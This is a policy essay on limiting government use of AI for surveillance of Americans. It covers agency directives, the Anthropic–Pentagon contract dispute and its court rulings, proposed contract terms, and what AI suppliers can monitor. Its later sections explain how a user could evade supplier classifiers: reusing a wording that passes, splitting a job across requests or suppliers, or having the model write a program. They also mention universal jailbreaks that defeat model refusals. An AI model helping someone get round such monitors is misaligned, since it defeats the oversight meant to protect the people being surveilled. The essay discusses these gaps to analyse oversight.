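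That same month Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, awarded a $125 million contract to Thomson Reuters Special Services. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the service will let ICE monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. ICE said it wanted data including social media posts, court and property records, international travel and phone locations. An earlier contractor, CACI, ran a similar service from 2020 to 2025 for about $106 million.

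Monitoring a million people is large-scale on any reading, and spotting crime before it happens requires predicting future behaviour. If the directive banned these things outright, inspectors would only have to find out whether the contractor uses AI to do them. The word "improper" means they must also decide whether the monitoring is proper, and the ban, as Wilkinson quotes it, gives no standard for deciding this. ICE says its own information office will assess whether any use of AI by Thomson Reuters for this work is consistent with the directive. ICE has not confirmed that the service uses AI at all, let alone a frontier model.

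The revised directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that waivers never expire and require no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and no notice to Congress or the public. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center expects any competent official to find a justification. An inspector who found the agency using AI to monitor a million people might therefore have to report that it had followed its rules.

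### The 2024 list and Europe's bans

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which covered AI in national security systems, had a better waiver procedure. An agency's chief AI officer could waive only the framework's risk-management steps, such as testing, not its nine prohibited uses. Each waiver required written reasons and lasted at most a year, though the officer could renew it. The officer had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days, and agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year.

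Some of the prohibited uses were worded more checkably than others. One item barred agencies from using AI to make the final decision on a person's immigration status, and an inspector could check that by looking at who made the decision. Another barred them from using AI with the "intent or purpose" of tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights. An agency tracking protesters could get around this ban by giving a second reason for tracking them.

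The list no longer applies, because President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind it "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This wording does not rule out surveillance that officials have authorised and consider lawful. The memorandum also refers to the privacy of "American citizens". The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that constitutional protections also cover noncitizens. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a more detailed policy, but it is unclear whether they have.

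Several bans in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 describe acts that an inspector could recognise. Nobody may use AI to build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person, and they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Other bans have familiar gaps. The Act forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a system that also uses other evidence may be legal.

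The Act's larger gap is its exemption for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. An intelligence service can therefore use a system on the population in ways that the Act bans for a police force investigating ordinary crime. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so an inspector could show that the Act applies by showing that the system also serves ordinary policing. But the inspector would first have to learn what else the system is used for, and the government holds that information.

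### One clause rewritten

Suppose a drafter wanted to replace the March sentence against intentional domestic surveillance. A version that two inspectors could apply might read as follows.

1. No office of a covered agency may use the model to analyse records about more than 100 covered people in any 30 days.
2. No covered agency may use the model to select covered people by their political opinions, religion or attendance at lawful protests, or to infer these things about them, however few people are involved.
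3. To "analyse" means to search, sort, link, summarise, score or draw inferences. It includes analysis by any program that the model runs or has written for the task. Everyone whose records go into the analysis counts, even if the answer does not mention them.
4. "Covered people" are everyone in the United States and all US persons abroad. An agency must count anyone whose status it has not established in writing.
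5. "Records" are information about identifiable people or their devices from any source, including public, purchased, donated and intercepted data and data from other agencies. Paragraph 1 does not apply to records the agency uses to pay, treat or manage its own workforce.
6. "Covered agencies" are all parts of the Pentagon, including the NSA, together with their contractors and anyone for whom they run a task.
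7. The Secretary of War may personally approve an exception to paragraph 1 for one named task, lasting up to 90 days. The approval must state the reasons and the maximum number of people, and must reach the Pentagon's inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees within three days. Nobody may approve an exception to paragraph 2.
8. Permission to use the model ends after 12 months unless both parties renew it in writing. The limits continue to apply to results already produced.

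The most important choice is to count everyone whose records go into the system. If only the people named in the answer counted, an agency could scan an entire city and ask for the 40 residents most likely to cause trouble without breaking the promise. The figure of 100 is arbitrary. A lower figure would send more routine work through the exception procedure until officials approved everything without reading it, and a higher one would leave more people unprotected. An agency could also split a large job among several offices, so an inspector should check the combined total as well.

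Paragraph 2 has no threshold because the FBI's worst abuses in the 1960s often involved a few individuals. It applies to what an analyst asked for, which can be checked in a log, regardless of the analyst's motives. Its categories of political opinions and religion come from the definition of sensitive purchased data in ODNI's *Commercially Available Information Fact Sheet* (2024). Paragraph 5 exempts the workforce because the clause would otherwise stop the Pentagon from using the model on its own payroll.

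In the redraft, the expiry date applies to the government's permission to use the model, not to the limits on that use. By contrast, the Space Force's rules on purchased data lapse after a year, and the protections lapse with them if nobody replaces them. Under the redraft, the government loses the model if nobody renews the permission, which gives it a reason to come back and explain how it has used the model.

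Precise wording encourages agencies to do things that fall just short of a breach, and it can miss uses that nobody foresaw, so a drafter might keep the broad promise alongside it. The redraft also doesn't protect foreigners abroad. Irion (2026) notes in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that even Anthropic objected only to domestic surveillance. The Pentagon refused Anthropic's much simpler ban on bulk data, so it would probably refuse this redraft too.

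Three borderline cases show how the two versions differ. In the first, a Pentagon analyst buys location data on 40,000 phones that have passed through a foreign port and asks the model which of their users meet regularly. Three hundred of the phones spend most nights at American addresses. Under the March language, one inspector could call those 300 incidental, while another could say the analyst knew they would be there. Under the redraft, both would find a breach, because 300 is more than 100. The analyst could have avoided the breach by using ordinary software to remove those phones before giving the model the data. ODNI's panel suggested that agencies consider this kind of filtering.

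The second case adapts one of Laperruque's scenarios. Troops deploy to an American city, and their commander's staff have the model read 3,000 residents' public posts for threats to soldiers. The Pentagon could say that reading public posts to protect its troops is not surveillance, and the March language would not clearly contradict it. The redraft forbids the task unless the Secretary has approved an exception. It also forbids the staff from asking the model which residents are likely to join a protest, regardless of what the Secretary has approved.

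In the third case, a contractor has the model write a program that finds travel patterns among two million people near the Mexican border. The model never receives any of the records, so one inspector might conclude that the contractor used AI only to write software. The redraft covers the program because the model wrote it for that task. But if another office finds the program a year later and runs it on different data, one inspector could call this a new task in which the model played no part, and another could disagree. The redraft then fails its own test. Extending it to every later use would restrict ordinary software for as long as anyone kept a copy. A drafter could instead have inspectors publish their rulings on such cases, with secret details removed, so that the next inspector starts from the same answer.

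## Putting the limits in a contract with the AI company

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids a customer from using a model in certain ways. Even a well-drafted restriction binds only those who sign the contract, namely the supplier and whichever office or contractor bought the model. How much the supplier can do with the restriction depends on the kind of contract.

### Three ways of buying a model

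The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the US government's main rulebook for contracts, and agencies buy most of their AI under its provisions for ordinary commercial products. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman explains that an agency buying this way starts from the seller's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy. To get wider rights, the agency has to negotiate and often pay extra. Instead of making a separate purchase, many agencies switch on an AI feature in office software they already license, or order from a catalogue whose terms were settled by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency.

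The Pentagon can also use an other-transaction agreement, a kind of contract outside the FAR for research, prototypes and some production. The two sides can negotiate almost all of its terms. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

In other cases the AI company sells to an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into its own product and sells that to the government. Anthropic's model, Claude, runs on the Pentagon's classified networks through a system made by the defence software company Palantir.

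| Way of buying | Who can enforce a limit on use | How disputes run | Must work continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase under the FAR | The AI company, if its use policy is part of the contract | Under the Contract Disputes Act, usually for money | Usually yes |
| Other-transaction agreement | The AI company, if it negotiated a limit | However the parties agreed; the Act does not apply | Only if the parties agreed that it must |
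| Sale through an integrator | The AI company against the integrator, and the integrator against the government | Under two separate contracts, each with its own procedure | Depends on both contracts |

The Contract Disputes Act is better suited to disputes over unpaid bills than to disputes over surveillance. If an agency breached its contract by using a model to profile a city's residents for six months, but paid its bills on time, the supplier might have no loss that money could compensate for. The residents would be harmed, but they are not parties to the contract. The supplier would also typically have to keep the model running while it pursued its claim.

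An other-transaction agreement could avoid these problems, because the parties could agree, for example, that a disputed use stops until somebody rules on it. But they could also agree to have no dispute procedure. Tillipman points out that OpenAI called its February deal an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying its legal type, so outsiders could not tell which rules applied.

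Integrators add another difficulty because the limit has to appear in two contracts. If the integrator accepts the AI company's policy but leaves it out of its own contract with the government, an analyst can ignore the policy without the government breaking any promise. The AI company can complain only to the integrator, which may depend on the Pentagon for much of its business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy that Anthropic's partners had accepted for military work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

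### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The limits at the centre of the 2026 dispute had applied since American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The policy for their use allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million agreement.

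In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance of Americans that AI would make possible.

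On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department in a memo on AI strategy to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering refusals that a company builds into its model as well as limits it writes into a contract.

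Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential.

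Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement, accepting the lawful-use standard Anthropic had rejected.

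Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns a similar risk from "any person". The supporting memo came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

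The government later told the California court that the section 3252 designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They said contractors could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

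The Pentagon meanwhile reached agreements with eight other suppliers in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the same month that Anthropic could not sign new defence contracts.

### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because cases under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It won the first case, over section 3252, on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

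Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence of this. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's hostile tone in the press. Lin called this an "empty invocation of national security". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

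On 25 September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 Act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, even without bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the ruling depended heavily on those two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it to deny a function, even if the company's reasons are honest.

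The absence of a remote off switch did not help Anthropic, because the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Restrictions in Claude had already stopped some government users from completing tasks. Lin had looked at one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

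The majority also saw no retaliation. Its reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, relied on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. It acted against the company only when Anthropic rejected a contract term. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same history. She noted that the usage restrictions were also two years old and that nobody in the government had called Anthropic a security risk until the disagreement became public.

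Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson based her dissent on the meaning of the 2018 Act and did not decide the free speech question. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. An openly stated contract term does not deceive anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that she warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

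Henderson's reading seems the more natural one, since nearly every software licence "declines to allow" something. The majority's strongest point is that a commander cannot easily plan around a model that might refuse a task. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of such a failure during an operation. But this worry applies to every supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description is equally true of the models the Pentagon bought instead.

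The two rulings can stand together, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018,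 though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

Part of the Pentagon's case was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. The D.C. Circuit still counted the episode among the reasons for doubting that Claude would work when needed. A supplier has to ask questions to find out whether its customer is keeping a promise, and after this ruling its lawyers may advise it not to.

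### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The GSA has proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. Tillipman reports that its first draft required suppliers to allow their systems to be used for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or carry out analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The GSA has since revised the draft, so that wording may not remain.

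Civilian agencies hold tax, benefit and immigration records, so such a clause could affect residents more directly than anything in a Pentagon contract. A cautious agency might also struggle to restore a limit it wanted to keep, because an office that orders from the GSA's catalogue has little power to change the terms the GSA negotiated.

### What a supplier can do about a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. But Tillipman observes that by the time a supplier terminates, the conduct has already happened. Termination also withdraws the model from every user, even if only one office broke the terms. And the supplier may not be able to withdraw it. The Washington Post reported that military commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it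 until a replacement was ready.

A supplier that does act risks losing far more than the contract. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told Lin's court that the designation and related restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was at least 20 times the agreement's maximum value of $100 million a year. The estimate is Anthropic's own and assumes that all the measures took full effect, which Lin's orders prevented. Even so, another supplier that discovered a breach would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

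Competition weakens the supplier's position further. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". If only one company insists on a limit, the government can use another company's model for the same surveillance.

Contract terms still have some value. OpenAI generally could not sue to defend strangers' constitutional rights, but Tillipman notes that it could argue that unlawful surveillance breached its own agreement. At least one party outside the government would then have grounds to complain, even where the contract only repeats the law. Public pressure may do more. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance language in March after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees supporting Anthropic's position. But people were responding to published wording, and they could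 not respond to a breach they didn't know about.

### Whether a company should set limits for a government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. The underlying objection is serious, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Even if many people welcome the limits that today's executives choose, their successors may choose limits that most people would hate. Michael gave an example in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's two limits. If so, an officer might have had to wait on the phone for a company executive while an operation was under way.

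Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

One reply to the objection is that suppliers routinely restrict what the government does with their products. Tillipman calls this "basic procurement law". When an agency buys a commercial product, it normally gets the same rights as other customers, and it can shop elsewhere if it wants more. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that not doing business with the company would have been less intrusive than a designation. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, answered that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

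This reply works well for limits that both sides know before they sign, because the Pentagon can compare the terms on offer and choose. It works less well where the supplier can reinterpret or tighten a limit during the contract, which Swingle said the government feared. A fixed text interpreted by an independent party would meet much of that concern and also stop the Pentagon from reinterpreting the limit in its own favour.

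Another reply is that legislatures could set the limits. If elected representatives ought to decide how the government uses AI on its own population, Congress has a better claim to do so than either Amodei or Hegseth. An "any lawful use" term lets the Pentagon decide for itself what is lawful when the question arises, usually without a court ruling. A statute would bind the government whichever company supplied the AI, so no company could win business by offering looser terms, or would have to risk revenue by insisting on a limit. Tillipman similarly argues that these questions belong to Congress and the courts. The drawback is that passing a law takes longer than negotiating a contract, which OpenAI and the Pentagon did in a few days.

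The democratic objection is persuasive against letting a company make the final decision on individual operations. It is much weaker against a company that declines to sell a product for surveillance, as long as the government can buy elsewhere. It does not justify keeping the terms secret, because voters cannot hold a government to a contract they have not seen.

### Terms that would help an inspector

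In the wording Tillipman quotes, Hegseth's memo requires freedom to use a model for any lawful purpose but does not forbid checking what the model was used for. A contract could therefore follow the memo and still include most of the terms below, although officials might resist them.

- Audit rights: an inspector from outside the office using the model may examine its records of use, and the inspector chooses which ones. The parties would need to negotiate this specially, because agencies that buy on commercial terms have trouble securing audit rights even for themselves.
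- Notice of new uses: the agency tells the inspector in writing before it gives the model to another office, connects it to a new source of personal data or puts it to a new kind of task. This is meant to prevent a repeat of the NSA's upstream collection, which the FISA court misunderstood for three years.
- Flow-down to integrators: any contractor that resells the model must repeat the limits and the audit rights in its own contract with the government and in those with its subcontractors. The AI company should be able to enforce them directly, so that it does not depend on an integrator to complain about its own customer.
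- A neutral arbiter with a security clearance, such as a retired judge whom both sides accept: the arbiter rules within a fixed number of days on whether a use is allowed, and can order it to stop in the meantime. The agency also agrees not to treat a question to the arbiter as a breach or a sign of hostility. That might have kept the Maduro episode from becoming evidence against Anthropic, though a contract term may not be able to stop a Secretary from using the 2018 Act.
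- Publication of the clause: both sides release the full wording of the limits and every later change to them, keeping back only operational details. Outsiders should not have to piece the terms together from social media posts or requests under freedom-of-information law.
- An order of priority: the contract states which term prevails when the supplier's filters block a request that the government considers lawful. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its filters, but its agreement also allows "all lawful purposes", and the published wording does not settle which comes first.

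## What the AI company can see and block

A supplier can object to a forbidden use only if it knows about that use. What it knows depends mostly on whose computers run the model and what data the contract lets it keep.

### One request, from the screen to the model and back

Suppose a Pentagon analyst has a file of phone locations and wants to know which phones were near each of two political rallies. She attaches the file and types her question. Her program turns this into a prompt, adding standing instructions she never sees and perhaps records from a database. If an integrator made the program, she may only press a button, and the software writes the whole prompt.

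The prompt crosses the agency's network to a server that checks her login. There, a classifier, a smaller model that scores text for signs of forbidden use, may check the prompt and can block it. If the prompt gets through, the main model either refuses the request or carries it out, perhaps by writing and running a program that compares the locations. Another classifier may check the answer on its way back. OpenAI calls the protective software around its model a "safety stack".

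Whoever operates the server can ordinarily read the prompts and answers as they pass through, because the model works on readable text. However, Forethought notes that contracts for government use often require zero data retention, which means that the supplier keeps no copy of them.

Anthropic's *Security and data handling* describes a similar arrangement for Claude for Government, the company's service for federal agencies. Requests pass through Anthropic's service to the model, but the service records only metadata about them, not their content. The transcripts and a log of the tools Claude used and the files it handled stay on the official's own computer. An agency can send some details of tool use to its own collection point, but none of this goes to Anthropic. If an inspector asked the company what an office had done with Claude months earlier, it could probably say little more than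 how much the office had used it, and the inspector would have to examine the office's computers.

Classified networks are even harder to see into because they have no connection to the public internet. In a letter opposing classified work, quoted by The Next Web, Google employees warned that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The national security version of Claude, for example, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software that produces them cannot block anything, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Someone on the government's side can presumably see the scores, so an inspector should ask for them.

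Reselling a model can remove the supplier's limits on its use as well as the supplier's ability to see that use. TechRadar, citing OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI banned military use of its models in 2023, but the Pentagon accessed them through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which had different policies.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
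| The supplier's own cloud | Prompts and answers as they pass; afterwards, only what it has agreed to keep | Individual requests or a whole account | Claude for Government, where Anthropic keeps only metadata |
| A classified cloud run by a third party | Whatever the government lets its cleared staff and software examine, which may be nothing | Individual requests, if its own classifiers run there and the government cannot switch them off | OpenAI's February agreement, by the company's account |
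| An integrator's product | Whatever the integrator passes on | Nothing directly; it can complain to the integrator or withhold the next model | Claude in Palantir's system |
| Model weights held by the government | Nothing | Nothing | Any model whose weights the government has downloaded |

Refusals that a company trains into its model operate in all four arrangements, but a government that holds the weights can train them out.

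One department can use several arrangements at once. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work. OpenAI's February agreement covers classified networks. OpenAI can learn little about what happens on one network from what it sees on the other.

### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its own limits

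OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" its limits rests on the cloud-only deployment, its own classifiers and its security-cleared staff.

Keeping the model in the cloud helps most with enforcing OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, since a drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a distant data centre. It does little to prevent surveillance, which involves analysing large files and is well suited to a data centre. OpenAI seems to recognise this, as its published answer on autonomous weapons cites the cloud-only deployment, but its answer on mass surveillance relies on the safety stack, the contract, existing law and its staff.

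OpenAI also doesn't own the cloud. *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Sriram, 2026) reports that the company agreed in March to sell its models to defence and other agencies through Amazon's cloud unit, for classified and unclassified work. OpenAI can still run its classifiers on Amazon's machines, but only with the access that the government and Amazon give it.

The classifiers are the strongest part of the claim because OpenAI can update them without retraining the model, adding checks as it learns of new kinds of misuse. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that the company wanted to keep this ability and to have researchers with security clearances track how the government used the technology. Google's position is weaker because it reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings whenever the government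 asks (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)).

When OpenAI first made its claim, part of the system behind it was still only planned. In early March its head of national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon had set aside three months to settle issues including the technical safety mechanisms.

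Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, made the best case for the arrangement in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, where he stressed that the opinions were his own. He thinks critics have paid too much attention to the contract's wording and too little to how OpenAI will carry it out. He writes that no safety stack is perfect, but that it doesn't need to be "given the 'mass' nature of mass surveillance". Someone who wants help with one forbidden task has to get past the classifier only once, but an agency that wants to watch a population has to get past it repeatedly. Even a classifier that caught one such request in a hundred would probably catch at least one of a thousand. Barak also wants companies to measure and track the risk of AI-enabled mass surveillance as they already do for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to start with the least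 risky government work.

His argument works well against an office that uses the model openly and often. But he assumes that the classifier has an independent chance of catching each request. If the analyst finds a wording that gets through, she can reuse it, and the classifier will probably make the same mistake a thousand times. She may not even need a thousand requests, because a model can write one program that sorts the records of two million people. The classifier may receive only a request for help with software.

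Purpose is harder to detect than scale. The analyst's question about the two rallies could be worded identically whether it came from investigators with a warrant looking for a bomber or from an official who wants a list of the president's opponents. A cleared OpenAI engineer who read it would need the case file to tell the difference. Barak concedes a similar problem when he imagines a tax agency where AI systems have replaced the officials and leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each system would see an ordinary audit and might not be able to tell why its superiors had chosen that person, whereas a human official, he points out, goes home and reads the news.

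An office with something to hide could also split the work. It could ask the model to tidy a table of phone locations in one request, match addresses to names in another, and summarise social media posts in a third, then join the results with ordinary software. A supplier that kept records could look for connections between the requests and recheck old ones when it improved its classifier, but under zero data retention it can do neither. OpenAI's published account of the agreement does not mention retention. Even full records would not be enough if the office sent each piece to a different company's model, and the Pentagon has agreements with several companies.

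There are still good reasons for zero data retention. A company's archive of government prompts would attract foreign spies and would contain personal information about the people the promise is supposed to protect. Keeping the records on the government's side, where an outside inspector can read them, would be safer, but then the inspector would be verifying the promise instead of the company.

If a cleared engineer recognises a breach, she may not be able to tell her own company. Security rules generally let her discuss classified work only with people who hold the right clearance and need to know about it, which could exclude most of OpenAI's managers and lawyers. Senator Wyden was in much the same position when he heard Clapper's false answer and could not publicly correct it. Forethought wants Congress to reform the rules for national security whistleblowers, especially so that they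 can talk to Congress. Barak accepts that companies cannot report everything they find on classified networks, but thinks they should at least make their process public. He adds that OpenAI's leaders have committed to announcing publicly if they start serving the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stay silent. Sriram notes that government contracts can help the company win large corporate customers, who often take them as a sign of reliability, so it could lose business elsewhere if it quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* asks whether OpenAI would really refuse if the Pentagon told it to remove a safeguard, given what had just happened to Anthropic. The company's on-site engineers are also there to help the customer, which makes it awkward for them to inspect it.

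Dario Amodei gave the harshest assessment in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in March, calling such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military settings. The percentages are a guess by a rival who had just lost the work, and he later apologised for the memo (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also had less information to work with under its own arrangement with the Pentagon. If OpenAI's system works as described, it improves on that arrangement and would probably catch a careless office. But it cannot establish that a careful one has stayed within the limits, so OpenAI's claim to verify that nobody crosses them is too strong.

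### Learning from conversations without reading them

Some of these problems would shrink if a supplier could study patterns of use over months without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this for its ordinary customers. *Clio* (2024) describes how it works, as does *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how private information can leak from Clio's results.

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out anything that identifies a person.
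2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into a chosen number of groups, or clusters. It places each answer with the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. A third model looks at examples from each group and writes a short title and a two-sentence summary.
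4. A fourth model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A summary that contains names or locations gets a 1, and one with only general details gets a 5.

The system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy. A staff member might start at "writing assistance" and work down to "assistance writing a dark comedy" without opening anyone's conversation.

Suppose Clio analysed a month of one military command's conversations. It might show that 40 per cent concerned drafting memos, 15 per cent fixing software and 3 per cent matching phone locations to home addresses. An inspector could ask about the last group, particularly if it was new that month. Because Clio looks across many conversations, it might also reveal that an office had split up a job and was doing all the parts, though it would not prove that anyone had combined the results.

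However, Clio's privacy protections would make the inspector's job harder. The inspector needs to know whether the phones were in Ohio or Syria, but the fourth model gives a summary a lower score if it names a place. Anthropic could add a fixed question about whether the records concern people in the United States, although the first model would often have to guess. An operation against only 20 journalists might not form its own group. The summaries describe tasks, so they would not show whether the analyst had a warrant.

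The conversations also have to be kept long enough for Clio to process them. Under zero data retention, Clio would have to run inside the government's own network before the conversations were deleted, and only the summaries would leave. The government might well classify the summaries too, since a list of what a military command asks an AI model to do would interest foreign intelligence services. An inspector with security clearance could still read them, even if the supplier could not.

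### Refusal by the model itself

A model trained to refuse surveillance requests can do so without anyone monitoring its use, wherever its weights are run. Companies already train their models to decline many kinds of request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined a user's request to rank targets for drone strikes. As the title suggests, the Pentagon wanted its own version to refuse less often, though both it and OpenAI deny that the final contract requires this. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic gives other suppliers another reason to train their models not to refuse.

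Users can also get around a model's refusals. Transformer cites a 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute said it could find "universal jailbreaks" for all AI systems. These techniques get a model to answer a wide range of requests it would normally refuse. A government has the time and staff to find them too.

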